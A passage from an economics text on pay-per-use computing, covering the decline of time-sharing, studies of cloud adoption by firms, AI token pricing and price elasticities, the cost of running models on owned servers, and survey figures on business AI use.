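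However, the spread of the PC does not by itself show that owning a computer leads to faster adoption than paying by use, because other conditions had changed too. PCs came with the packaged programs that small firms had lacked in 1970. Stein recalled that customers had used outside services partly because they could not hire enough programmers and operators, and that this shortage eased as more young people trained in computing. Large firms could also buy software that let their own mainframes serve many users at once, so some kept time-sharing but stopped buying it from an outside supplier.

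Suppliers disagreed about when time-sharing declined. Crandall thought revenue peaked in 1978 or 1979, Rawlings thought customers had enough alternatives by the mid-1980s, and Brook put the end closer to 1990. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz conclude that time-sharing remained a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the PC began to make it obsolete.

Recollections after thirty years need some caution. Brook remembered GE's service earning about $300 million in 1974, but Datapro reported at the time that Control Data had overtaken GE with revenue of just over $100 million. The suppliers also had an interest in blaming the decline on technology rather than on their own decisions. Still, Datapro had noticed customers leaving for minicomputers well before the industry's peak, which supports the main part of the suppliers' account.

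Some suppliers survived by selling things that a customer could not get by buying a computer. Interactive Data Corporation had always charged for financial data as well as processor time, and the price of one security on one day cost around 5 cents. Its revenue kept growing through the early 1980s, and in 2009 Wyman said the company was doing better than ever.

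## Cloud computing and the firms that rent it

Amazon brought back computing by the hour in 2006, more than twenty years after the personal computer began to make time-sharing obsolete. A firm could rent a small server over the internet for $0.10 an hour (Jin and McElheran, 2017, *Economies before Scale*) and stop paying when it had finished. Economists can track how firms used these services more closely than they can for electricity or time-sharing, because official surveys have collected data from thousands of firms and suppliers' computers record what customers do.

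### What a cloud customer pays for

Cloud suppliers own computers and sell the use of them over the internet. Some sell finished programs, such as email. Others sell a platform on which customers run their own programs, or sell raw processing power and storage.

Cloud suppliers mostly rent out processing power as virtual machines, which are parts of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer. Brand, Demirer and colleagues explain in *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* (2025) that a customer can usually start a virtual machine within seconds and pays a fixed rate until it shuts the machine down. The rate is the same whether the machine is busy or idle. IBM's meters in the 1960s were more favorable to customers because they stopped whenever the processor was waiting.

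The bill is the hourly price multiplied by the number of machines and the number of hours, so 100 machines for one hour cost the same as one machine for 100 hours. This suits firms whose needs change suddenly. When the online video company Animoto made its service available through Facebook, it went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days. At $0.10 an hour each, the 3,450 extra servers would have cost $345 an hour. A firm using its own equipment would have had to buy and install them, and would still have owned them if its new users had lost interest.

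Many cloud customers don't pay only for what they use. Suppliers give discounts to customers who commit for one or three years, and they usually sell email and office software for a flat monthly fee per user.

Prices also fell as the cloud spread. Duso and Schiersch (2022) report in *Let's Switch to the Cloud* that Amazon's virtual machines cost about half as much at the end of 2016 as in 2009, after Microsoft, Google and others had entered the market. As with purchased electricity, the number of customers therefore grew because of lower prices as well as pay-per-use pricing.

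### How far the cloud has spread

In the European Union (EU), 18 per cent of firms with at least ten employees paid for cloud services in 2014, 24 per cent in 2018 and 41 per cent in 2021. The share reached 53 per cent in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The table gives the shares by firm size, using Duso and Schiersch's figures for 2021 and Eurostat figures republished by Talanews (2026) for 2025.

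| Employees | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 32% | 49% |
| 50 to 249 | 53% | 67% |
| 250 or more | 72% | 85% |
| All firms surveyed | 41% | 53% |

This is fairly slow for a service that needs no equipment beyond a computer and a good internet connection. If every firm will eventually use the cloud, the rise from 18 to 53 per cent in 11 years implies a speed, b, of about 0.15 in the logistic formula. At that speed, the cloud would take about 15 years to spread from a quarter of firms to three quarters. That is longer than the video recorder took in American homes, but much shorter than the clothes washer took. The pandemic sped up adoption after 2019, so the underlying speed may be lower.

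Small firms still lag well behind large ones. The gap narrowed from 40 percentage points in 2021 to 35 in 2025, but the threshold model predicts a much larger drop once firms no longer had to buy servers. The survey exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it counts a large firm as a user if any of its departments pays for a cloud service. It also omits the smallest firms, which in the United States were the most frequent users after firms with more than 1,000 employees. Even so, the cost of equipment was probably not the main obstacle for the firms in the table.

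Cloud use varies widely across the EU, although the big suppliers sell much the same services throughout it. In 2021, 75 per cent of Finnish firms used the cloud, compared with 13 per cent of Bulgarian firms. *Characterizing the Usage Intensity of Public Cloud*, an analysis of suppliers' revenue by country, links heavier use to higher national income, better internet connections and a more skilled population.

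Most European users have also moved only simple tasks. Among firms that paid for cloud services in 2025, 85 per cent used them for email, but only 28 per cent rented computing power to run their own software, EUbusiness reports in *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025*. The firms renting computing power made up about 15 per cent of all those surveyed. The rest had not replaced any of their own servers with virtual machines, the equivalent of a factory replacing its generator with purchased power.

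Brand and colleagues cite research finding that nearly 80 per cent of US firms use the cloud in some form, while Duso and Schiersch cite an estimate of 7 per cent for 2016. Adoption is unlikely to have grown that quickly, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions of cloud use.

### Young factories and cheap experiments

The managers of a new factory don't yet know how much they will sell or which software will suit them. Suppose they want to try three systems for scheduling work, only one of which will turn out to be useful. If they must spend $30,000 on equipment and licences for each, finding the useful one could cost $90,000. If they can rent each system for a few months for $2,000, finding it costs at most $6,000. Managers of an older factory gain less from renting because they already know more about what they need.

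Jin and McElheran tested this idea on about 26,000 American manufacturing plants between 2006 and 2014. Among plants in their first five years, those that spent more on information technology (IT) services, such as cloud computing, were more likely to survive, grew faster and were more productive. Young plants that invested more in their own IT equipment were more likely to fail, although those that survived were also more productive.

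Cheap experiments are only one possible explanation, so Jin and McElheran looked for evidence that would distinguish it from others. Older plants gained little from the cloud. If it had simply made computing cheaper, they should have gained at least as much as young plants, since they were better organised to use it. The pattern was also just as strong at new plants belonging to large companies, which have easier access to money. It should have been weaker there if pay-per-use pricing helped young firms mainly by sparing them the need to borrow.

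The gains were also concentrated in industries where plants' use of their capacity varied most from quarter to quarter, which Jin and McElheran treat as a sign of uncertainty. Even older plants in those industries gained something from IT services, as one would expect if the benefit comes from being able to put off committing to equipment.

These results are associations, and the evidence for a causal effect is weaker. The census did not measure cloud use directly, and a plant's spending on IT services could include other things, such as data processing by an outside firm. Managers who bought many servers in a plant's first years may also have taken bigger risks elsewhere, which would help explain the failures. Jin and McElheran found that productivity rose only after the spending on services, so successful plants having more to spend does not fully explain the link. When they tried to isolate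 the causal effect with an instrument, some of the estimates were implausibly large.

### British firms that got fibre broadband

*Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2025) uses data on 8,251 firms from a UK Office for National Statistics survey that asked about the cloud, covering 2008, 2013 and 2015. The researchers had to account for the possibility that growing firms may be more likely to choose the cloud, which would make it look more useful than it is.

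Their instrument was fibre broadband, which British Telecom installed in local telephone exchanges between 2009 and 2014. Older connections were slow at sending data out of the firm, which most cloud services require. Fibre was much faster, but only for firms near the exchange, because the last part of the connection was still copper wire. In engineering tests, the speed fell from 80 megabits a second at 200 metres to 17 at 2,000 metres. The first step was to predict which firms would use the cloud:

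cloud_it = α_i + α_t + β₁ fibre_i,t−1 + β₂ (fibre_i,t−1 × distance_i) + γX_it + ε_it

Here cloud_it is 1 if firm i used the cloud in year t, fibre_i,t−1 is 1 if its exchange had fibre a year earlier, and distance_i is how far the firm was from the exchange. As in the cotton-mill study, α_i allows for lasting differences between firms and α_t for differences between years. X_it covers other features, such as foreign ownership. The second step was to test whether firms grew more when fibre made them more likely to use the cloud.

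This method works only if fibre reached firms for reasons unrelated to their prospects. In an earlier version of the study (2020), DeStefano and colleagues argue that it did. Some telephone exchanges still stand where engineers put them in the nineteenth century, when a few kilometres of distance made no difference to a call. When fibre arrived depended partly on how many engineers were available, and in one part of London it came almost two years late because residents disliked the colour of the street cabinets. Firms' growth just before the programme did not predict when they would get fibre.

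The estimates show that young firms, no more than ten years old in 2008, took on more staff, sold more and became more productive when they adopted the cloud. Older firms did not grow, and their productivity improved only slightly. They reorganised instead, closing some sites and opening fewer new ones. In both groups, work moved farther from headquarters.

The main weakness is that firms can use fibre for much more than the cloud. Suppose that fibre makes firms 10 percentage points more likely to use the cloud and raises their employment by 2 per cent. If the cloud caused all of that growth, it must have raised employment by 20 per cent at the firms that switched. But if half of the growth came from better video calls with customers, the true figure is 10 per cent. A small side effect of fibre can therefore make the cloud's effect look much larger than it is. DeStefano and colleagues checked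 whether fibre also led firms to buy more computers per employee, sell more online or track goods with radio tags, and found little sign that it did. These checks are useful, but they don't cover everything a faster connection makes possible.

The results for older firms also changed between versions of the study. In the 2020 version, which counted only firms up to five years old as young, older firms grew too, but less than young ones. Young firms gained more in every version, which agrees with the American evidence.

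Yet 17 per cent of young firms used the cloud, averaged over the three survey years, compared with 24 per cent of older firms. Something other than the price of equipment, perhaps a lack of skilled staff, seems to have kept many young firms from using a service that would have helped them.

### Whether firms stop buying equipment

If cloud services replace owned equipment, firms that adopt them should invest less in IT. In the British study, investment per employee fell by 42 per cent with adoption. It fell more among older firms and showed no clear change among young ones, which may have had less equipment to replace.

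Duso and Schiersch studied German firms in 2014 and 2016 and found that cloud users in every sector invested as much in IT as other firms. Cloud users produced more per worker in manufacturing and in information and communication services. To account for firms choosing whether to adopt the cloud, the study used the availability of broadband in each municipality. The productivity result for information and communication services is less secure, because broadband helped to predict cloud use only in manufacturing.

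German firms may have used the cloud differently from British firms. Niebel and Schomburg (2024), in *Cloud Computing, ICT Investments and Productivity*, cite a 2022 survey of 478 German firms in which only 9 per cent planned to move all their systems to the cloud, while 21 per cent mainly used it alongside equipment they already had. The German data also cover a shorter period than the British data. A firm that bought servers in 2013 had little reason to scrap them by 2016, and the saving would appear only when it decided not to replace them.

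Another possibility is that firms buy fewer servers and spend the savings on other technology. Niebel and Schomburg compared industries in 17 European countries from 2014 to 2020. Where more firms adopted the cloud, investment in computer hardware fell, especially in services, but total investment in information and communication technology did not. This fits both sets of results reasonably well, although industry averages can't show which firms cut back.

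### Learning not to waste machines

The study by Brand and colleagues had the most detailed records of any of these studies, covering over a billion virtual machines used by nearly 100,000 firms. It measured how much of its rented computing power each firm needed. A machine counted as idle if the firm never used it, and as too large if a smaller one could have handled its peak load over seven days.

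Suppose a new customer rents ten virtual machines with eight processor cores each, or 80 cores in all. Two machines are idle, and the work on four others would fit on machines half the size. The customer needs only 48 cores, so its "compute productivity" is 48/80, or 60 per cent. If it shuts down the idle machines and replaces one of the oversized ones with a machine half the size, it pays for 60 cores. Its productivity rises by a third, to 80 per cent, and its bill falls by a quarter.

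New customers became 33 per cent more productive, on average, in their first year. By the end of the fourth year they were 44 per cent more productive than at the start, and after that they stopped improving. Three quarters of the gain therefore came in the first year, but the rest took longer than in most earlier studies of how firms learn from experience.

Firms with above-average productivity managed their rented machines more closely. They cut their capacity much more at weekends and were more than twice as likely to notice an idle machine and shut it down. They also used a wider variety of machines. Departments learned partly by renting unfamiliar types of machine and dropping those that did not suit them, which is cheap to do when firms pay by use.

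Departments within a firm learned little from one another about using the cloud. When an experienced firm set up a new department on the cloud, that department started out less productive than the rest of the firm and had to improve over time.

Every idle hour adds to the bill, but this waste probably persists because the people who start the machines don't pay for them, as with the time-sharing terminals that employees overused in 1970. Brand and colleagues calculate that customers could do the same work with 21 per cent less computing power if every firm did as well as the one at the 80th percentile.

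Compute productivity is a narrow measure that doesn't show whether a firm's software was well written, or whether the firm made better products or earned more. A firm could rent the right machines and still run nothing worthwhile on them. The four years cover learning one fairly technical skill, and reorganising a business around new technology probably takes longer.

Niebel and Schomburg describe a 2021 study of British firms by Romanko, which found that productivity fell when a firm adopted the cloud, because setup was costly, and then rose by about 1 per cent a year. The average firm needed two to three years to make up the initial loss, and small firms recovered faster.

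### Tax breaks for buying equipment

Governments often encourage firms to invest by cutting taxes for those that buy equipment. A firm can normally deduct cloud fees from its taxable profit in the year it pays them, but must deduct the cost of a server over several years. In 2008 the UK introduced the Annual Investment Allowance, which let firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once, up to a limit. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, a firm that bought a £10,000 server would save £2,000 in tax in the first year, instead of £400 a year if it had to spread the cost evenly over five years.

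The government changed the ceiling repeatedly, which created a natural experiment. When the ceiling was £50,000, a firm that usually invested £75,000 a year had no extra reason to buy a server, because its usual spending already exceeded the limit. When the ceiling rose to £100,000 in 2010, the same purchase qualified. In *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?*, DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues (2024) used firms' investment in 2005 and 2006, before anyone knew of the allowance, to work out which firms gained this incentive.

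By 2013 those firms had increased their investment in computer hardware by 41 per cent relative to the others. They were also 16.5 percentage points less likely to use the cloud, in a sample where 28 per cent of firms used it. The allowance reduced the use of cloud databases and file storage, which a firm could instead run on a server it bought. It had no clear effect on cloud email or office software.

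Just under half of British firms gained the incentive. If the incentive made each of them about 16 percentage points less likely to use the cloud, the share of all firms using it was about 7 points lower than it would otherwise have been. That share was growing by about 6 points a year, so the allowance delayed the spread of the cloud by a little over a year.

The firms that gained the incentive tended to be smaller, and smaller firms use the cloud less anyway. DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues accounted for firm size and got similar results, and the lack of effect on email also suggests that size doesn't explain them. They could not check whether cloud use had followed the same trend in both groups before the allowance began, because no British firm in their data used the cloud then.

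It is also debatable whether the allowance was unfair to the cloud. Firms could already deduct cloud fees at once, so in one respect the allowance gave owned servers the same treatment. But the large suppliers invested far more than the ceiling and had to deduct most of their server costs slowly. The same server therefore got better tax treatment in a small firm's office than in a supplier's data centre, and the suppliers presumably passed some of the difference on to customers.

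Andres, DeStefano and colleagues (2020), in *Capital Incentive Policies in the Age of Cloud Computing*, looked for a similar effect in Germany. The policy there was a grant rather than a tax break, and it paid up to 40 per cent of the cost of investment projects in poorer regions. Firms that could apply for it were 2.1 percentage points less likely to use the cloud. This is weak evidence, since the difference could easily be due to chance or to other features of those regions.

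The British firms that gained the subsidy for buying equipment were also about 18 percentage points less likely to analyse very large data sets. They could have done this work on their own servers, but those were apparently a poor substitute for the cloud when a task needed a lot of computing power for a short time.

### When owning costs less

Some firms have gone back to owning servers. Dropbox moved most of its customers' files from Amazon's servers to its own in the mid-2010s and reported lower infrastructure costs afterwards. The software company 37signals announced in 2022 that it was leaving the cloud to save money. Both accounts come from companies that were pleased with their decisions, and they don't show how common such moves are.

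The arithmetic is the same as for the reaper. At $0.10 an hour, a virtual machine that runs all year costs $876. Suppose that a firm can buy a similar server for $1,000, use it for four years and spend $150 a year on power and upkeep, so that it costs $400 a year. Owning is then cheaper for a firm that needs the machine for more than 4,000 hours a year, or a little under half the time. (The costs of owning are invented.)

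Few firms need the same amount of computing all year. Suppose an online shop needs 10 machines at all times and 100 machines for 200 hours before Christmas.

| Plan | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Own 100 machines | $40,000 |
| Rent all machines by the hour | $10,560 |
| Own 10 machines and rent 90 at the peak | $5,800 |

Renting everything costs about a quarter as much as owning everything, but the cheapest plan is to own the machines that are always busy and rent the rest. A company like Dropbox stores a large and fairly predictable amount of data, so most of its need is steady.

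Before buying servers, a firm must also be confident that it will keep needing them. If the shop closed after a year and could not resell its servers, each would have cost it $1,150, compared with $876 to rent one all year. A 40 per cent discount for a one-year commitment would have cut the rental cost to $526. Suppliers can use such discounts to keep many of the steady customers who would otherwise buy. Owners also need staff to run the equipment, which is a much smaller burden for a firm with thousands of servers than for one with ten.

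The older plants in Jin and McElheran's study fit this account. Whatever their size, they gained from IT mainly through equipment they owned, probably because their managers knew what they needed and could adapt the equipment to it. Renting may also have helped managers choose what to buy. Among young plants that survived, those that spent more on IT services early on went on to get higher returns from the equipment and software they bought.

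## AI priced by the token: what it costs and how use responds

A firm that buys tokens pays only for the text that an AI model reads and writes. Unlike a firm that rents a virtual machine, it pays nothing for idle time, which makes this the closest case so far to pure pay-per-use. The firm's software connects to the model, which runs on the supplier's computers, through an application programming interface (API).

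### What goes into a token bill

Suppliers charge one price for input tokens, which the customer sends, and a higher price for output tokens, which the model writes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, explain that a model can take in a prompt in a single pass but has to write its answer step by step, which takes more computing. In late 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these prices per million tokens:

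| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also costs $8 for input and $40 for output.

In an example from Anthropic, an agent spends an hour on a coding job with Opus 5.5, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 15,000. The input costs 20 cents, the output 30 cents and running the session 8 cents, for a total of 58 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from a cache, the total falls to 43 cents.

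A cache stores the supplier's work on a passage that the customer sends repeatedly, such as a long manual. Storing a passage for five minutes costs 25 per cent more than the normal input price, but each later reading costs 2.5 to 10 per cent of that price. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of work that can wait, much as power companies and time-sharing suppliers charged less at off-peak hours. Customers can pay double for faster output from Fable 5.2.

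Customers also pay for text they never see. Many models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the API hides these "reasoning tokens" but bills for them. In the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, the developer meharaz733 discusses a request with 500 ordinary input tokens, 2,000 cached input tokens, 3,000 reasoning tokens and 300 tokens of visible answer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the request would cost 13.7 cents, including 12 cents for the hidden reasoning.

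Unlike a kilowatt-hour, a token varies in size from model to model. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Pricing* says that its models from Claude 4.7 onwards divide the same text into about 30 per cent more tokens than earlier models. Opus 4.7 cost the same per token as Opus 4.6, so customers paid about 30 per cent more to process the same document.

### Six years of falling prices

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, traces the price of input tokens from June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 at $60 per million. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million, 600 times less, and it does better on most tests than GPT-4, a much stronger model than GPT-3. Google had introduced the $0.10 price in February 2025, so the price had halved about every six months until then.

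Du credits almost all of the fall to better software and model design, and almost none to cheaper hardware. For example, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 671 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the computing work 18-fold. However, Du attributes to software and design whatever the other factors don't explain, so their share could also include the effect of suppliers accepting lower profits.

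Competition probably pushed profits down. In May 2024 DeepSeek began selling a model for $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI soon followed with one at $0.15. Du finds a break in the price trend that May, with a p-value of 0.005. But the test selected the month with the strongest break, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Per-token pricing began before most of the fall in AI prices, just as metering began before most of the fall in Chicago's electricity prices, so pay-per-use pricing alone can't explain the growth in AI use since 2020.

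The best models did not become cheaper in the same way. Du sorts models into three price tiers and fits a curve to each:

P(t) = P₀e^(−λt)

Here P₀ is the starting price, λ is the rate of decline and t is the time in years. The price halves every ln 2/λ years, which is 1.10 years for models under $0.50, 1.55 years for those between $0.50 and $5, and 3.59 years for those above $5. The curve for models above $5 explains only 3 per cent of the variation in price, so there is hardly any trend. Even for models under $0.50, the curve explains only 19 per cent.

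Du attributes this to the large premium that suppliers could charge for models that reason before answering. OpenAI's first such model, o1, cost $15 per million input tokens. DeepSeek then offered a rival, R1, for $0.55, which Du takes as evidence that the premium reflected market power and not cost. This is plausible, but it assumes that DeepSeek was covering its costs and that the two models used similar amounts of computing per token.

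Du's tier definitions also help keep the top tier expensive, because they exclude any model that costs less than $5 from it, however capable the model is. GPT-4 cost $30 in March 2023. Its successor GPT-4o cost $5 in May 2024, and GPT-4.1 cost $2 in April 2025. Customers who were content with GPT-4's abilities saw a steep fall in price that the top tier's average does not reflect.

Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by following the price of a given level of ability. The price of what the best models could do in 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models.

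Prices for top models have since gone both up and down. OpenAI charged $1.75 for input and $14 for output with GPT-5.3, then $10 and $50 with the more capable GPT-6 Astra, and then $8 and $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces the same cut, from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 to $8 and $40. The input price of Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper model, fell from $1 for version 4.5 to $0.10 for version 5.5. Anthropic's customers can now choose between models whose input prices differ 80-fold.

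### Why a cheaper token may not mean a cheaper task

A 2,000-token answer at $10 per million tokens costs 2 cents. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, might use 2 million tokens. At $2 per million, the task would cost $4, or 200 times as much as the answer, even though the price per token is one-fifth as high.

Agents use so many tokens largely because they read the same text again and again. An agent that is fixing a program might open a file, change it, run a test and study the result, and the text from each step becomes part of the input for the next. If each step adds a tokens, the total input over n steps is

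a + 2a + … + na = an(n + 1)/2

After 50 steps of 1,600 tokens each, the record of the work is 80,000 tokens long, but the customer has paid for 2.04 million tokens of input.

Caching removes most of this cost. At Opus 5.5's prices, 2.04 million input tokens cost $8.16. If the agent stores each new passage and reads the rest from the cache, the same input costs about $0.79. That saving is far larger than any recent cut in the price of a leading model, but the customer gets it only if the software is designed to reuse text this way.

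*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links agents to the growth of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many suppliers. Its weekly volume rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Some of that growth came from new customers, and even a single customer's token use may grow much more than the work done, so token counts are a poor guide to depth of use.

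For many tasks, the token bill is also small compared with the cost of mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compare models by the total

cost per task = C + λ_L L + λ_E e

where C is the token bill, L is the waiting time, e is the chance of an error, and λ_L and λ_E are what waiting and an error cost the customer. Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1 cents a task and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while a better one costs 10 cents and is wrong 4 per cent of the time. If waiting costs nothing, the better model is worth using whenever a mistake costs more than $1.65.

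Zellinger and Thomson tested 2025 models on difficult mathematics questions and found that models that reason before answering were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 1 cent. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. They estimate that a diagnostic error costs $333 in malpractice payments alone, so a clinic would have little reason to choose a model for its low price.

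### How much use responds to price

Economists measure how use responds to price by the elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1 per cent rise in price. At an elasticity of −1, a price cut leaves total spending about the same, because use grows enough to offset it.

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sorted a million API exchanges from August 2025 by type of task. After they allowed for differences in occupation and in how people worked with the model, a task that cost 1 per cent more appeared 0.29 per cent less often. Without those adjustments, more expensive tasks tended to be more common. Computing and mathematical work, for example, cost over 50 per cent more per task than sales work but made up far more of the total.

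Tasks differed in cost mainly because some needed more tokens, so the study compares long tasks with short ones and doesn't directly measure how customers respond to a price change. If long tasks also tend to be more valuable, a real price cut could raise use by more than the estimate implies.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed over 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter and found an even weaker link between price and use. Models priced 10 per cent lower were used only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more. Claude Sonnet 4 cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet customers used about 45 per cent more of it. These comparisons understate how sensitive customers are to price, because expensive models are generally better and their quality attracts customers whom the price would otherwise put off.

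Demirer and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of price. They tracked daily price changes at companies selling access to the same open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. When a company raised its price by 1 per cent, use of its version fell by slightly more than 1 per cent. Many of the customers who cut back probably switched to another company selling the same model, so total AI use would respond less.

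| Study | What it compares | Elasticity | Change in use if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | Tasks that differ in cost | −0.29 | 22% more |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Models that differ in price | −0.05 to −0.07 | 4–5% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Suppliers of the same model | Slightly beyond −1 | Slightly more than double, for that supplier |

The last column assumes that the elasticity stays the same over such a large change, which is far from certain.

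### Firms that have not started

All three estimates come from the records of customers who already buy tokens. Those records don't include firms that have never tried AI, whether because of the price or for some other reason. Lisk (2026), who also models demand on OpenRouter, had to assume the size of the rest of the market. Weak price response among existing customers therefore doesn't show that lower prices fail to attract new ones.

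The earlier threshold for pay-per-use customers, L/(s − p), shows roughly how many tasks a year a customer would need before adopting AI saves money, where p is now the token bill for each task. If learning and setup (L) cost $20,000 a year and AI saves $2 of staff time on each invoice (s), the threshold is 20,000/(2 − p) invoices a year.

- If the tokens cost 5 cents an invoice, the firm needs 10,256 invoices a year to make AI worthwhile.
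- If the tokens are free, it still needs 10,000.

Token prices can matter much more for agents. With the same set-up cost, an agent that saves $10 of staff time and uses $4 of tokens per task is worthwhile above 3,333 tasks a year. Halving the token price lowers this threshold to 2,500.

Appel and colleagues describe one set-up cost that cheaper tokens would not reduce. To draft a sales strategy for an important client, a model needs the client's records and what the account manager has learned from years of working with that client. A firm may have to collect and organise such information before the model is much use. In the API data, tasks with 1 per cent more input had only 0.38 per cent more output, so longer and more complex work seems to need disproportionately more background information.

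### Running a model on owned hardware

A firm can escape the meter by buying a server and running an open-weight model on it. Suppose a server with eight specialised chips costs $300,000 and lasts four years, power and upkeep cost $25,000 a year, and half of an engineer's time costs $100,000. The total is $200,000 a year. Suppose also that the server can process 20,000 tokens a second, or about 631 billion a year. (These figures are invented, and real ones vary greatly with the model and the chips.)

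Owning is cheaper than paying by the token if the server is busy for more than a share u of the time:

u = A/(pC)

where A is the yearly cost of owning, C is the server's yearly capacity in millions of tokens and p is the price of a million tokens from a supplier.

The table assumes three input tokens for every output token and no discounts. It uses Anthropic's prices and, for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, the $0.14 input price listed in gentic.news' *LLM API Pricing 2026* (2026). For that model, it assumes output costs three times as much as input. It also assumes that a firm with ten servers needs no more of the engineer's time than a firm with one.

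| Alternative to owning | Average price per million tokens | Break-even use with one server | Break-even use with ten servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4.00 | 8% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.20 | Never | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.21 | Never | 83% |

Compared with using Sonnet 5.5, owning one server pays for itself at about 137 million tokens a day, provided that the open-weight model does the work equally well. But the firm could also save about 95 per cent of its Sonnet bill by buying DeepSeek's tokens from a supplier. Compared with that option, a single server never pays for itself, and ten servers must be busy 83 per cent of the time to break even.

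Few firms have work that steady. Servers used only during a 50-hour working week run 30 per cent of the time. A firm could run non-urgent work at night, but Anthropic's batch service sells tokens for such work at half price, and at Haiku's batch price even ten servers never pay for themselves.

The price of tokens may also fall during the life of the server, which adds to the value of waiting before buying one. If prices in Sonnet's tier kept halving every 1.55 years, the rate Du estimates, they would average 47 per cent of today's level over four years. The break-even point for one server would then rise from 8 to 17 per cent.

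Some firms have reasons other than cost to run their own models. Anthropic by default keeps data from customers of its Fable models for 30 days to monitor safety. This may deter firms with confidential files, as sharing a computer did under time-sharing. Firms may also want to avoid losing access to a model, as customers of Fable 5 temporarily did.

Another reason is the risk that a supplier will raise its price once a customer depends on it. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* suggests that suppliers who charge the same price for every token are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit, which they may not do forever. Open-weight models offer some protection, even to firms that own no servers. Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 companies supplied some of these models, at prices about 90 per cent below those of closed models with similar test scores.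 Yet open-weight models consistently accounted for less than 30 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, so many customers evidently saw advantages in closed models that the tests did not measure.

### Bills that are hard to predict

A customer controls how much text to send but not how much the model writes back. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, argue that this makes it hard for firms to budget. They had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite 15,961 real prompts, making polite ones blunt and blunt ones polite, and compared the answers to the two versions. After adjusting for prompt length, they found that polite prompts produced answers about 14 tokens shorter.

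Politeness has a real but small effect on answer length. Answers to blunt prompts averaged 496 tokens, and answers to polite ones were about 3 per cent shorter. At the study's price of $12 per million output tokens, a firm sending a million prompts would save about $170 by being polite, on an output bill of about $6,000.

The length of answers varied far more for other reasons, with a standard deviation of about 292 tokens. The cost of a single request is therefore uncertain, but a firm that sends thousands of requests can rely on the average. Over 10,000 unrelated requests, the standard deviation of the average length is 292/√10,000, or about 3 tokens, which is 0.6 per cent of the bill.

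A firm is more likely to exceed its budget when many requests get longer at once, for example because it adopts a new model that reasons for longer or gives its agents harder tasks. In the earlier example of an agent using Opus 5.5 with caching, the input for a 25-step task costs 30 cents. If the task takes 100 steps, the input costs $2.38, about eight times as much. A manager who can't tell in advance which tasks will take 100 steps may restrict the use of agents, even if they are worth their cost on average.

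Some price lists also contain sudden jumps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles the input price for the whole request and raises the output price by half. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, while one of 273,000 costs $5.46.

Customers can limit the length of each answer, but hidden reasoning also counts toward the limit. A model could reach the limit before writing any of the answer, and the customer would still have to pay.

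## How fast and how deeply firms have adopted AI

AI is spreading among firms about three times as fast as the cloud did, but most firms that use AI apply it to only a few tasks. Token pricing probably explains little of this speed, because many people use free or flat-fee tools.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. In early October 2026, 24.6 per cent had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks, up from 17.3 per cent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

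Earlier figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7 per cent of businesses answered yes to that question in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025. The share rose to about 18 per cent when the Bureau broadened the wording. The next figures may not be comparable either, because on 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

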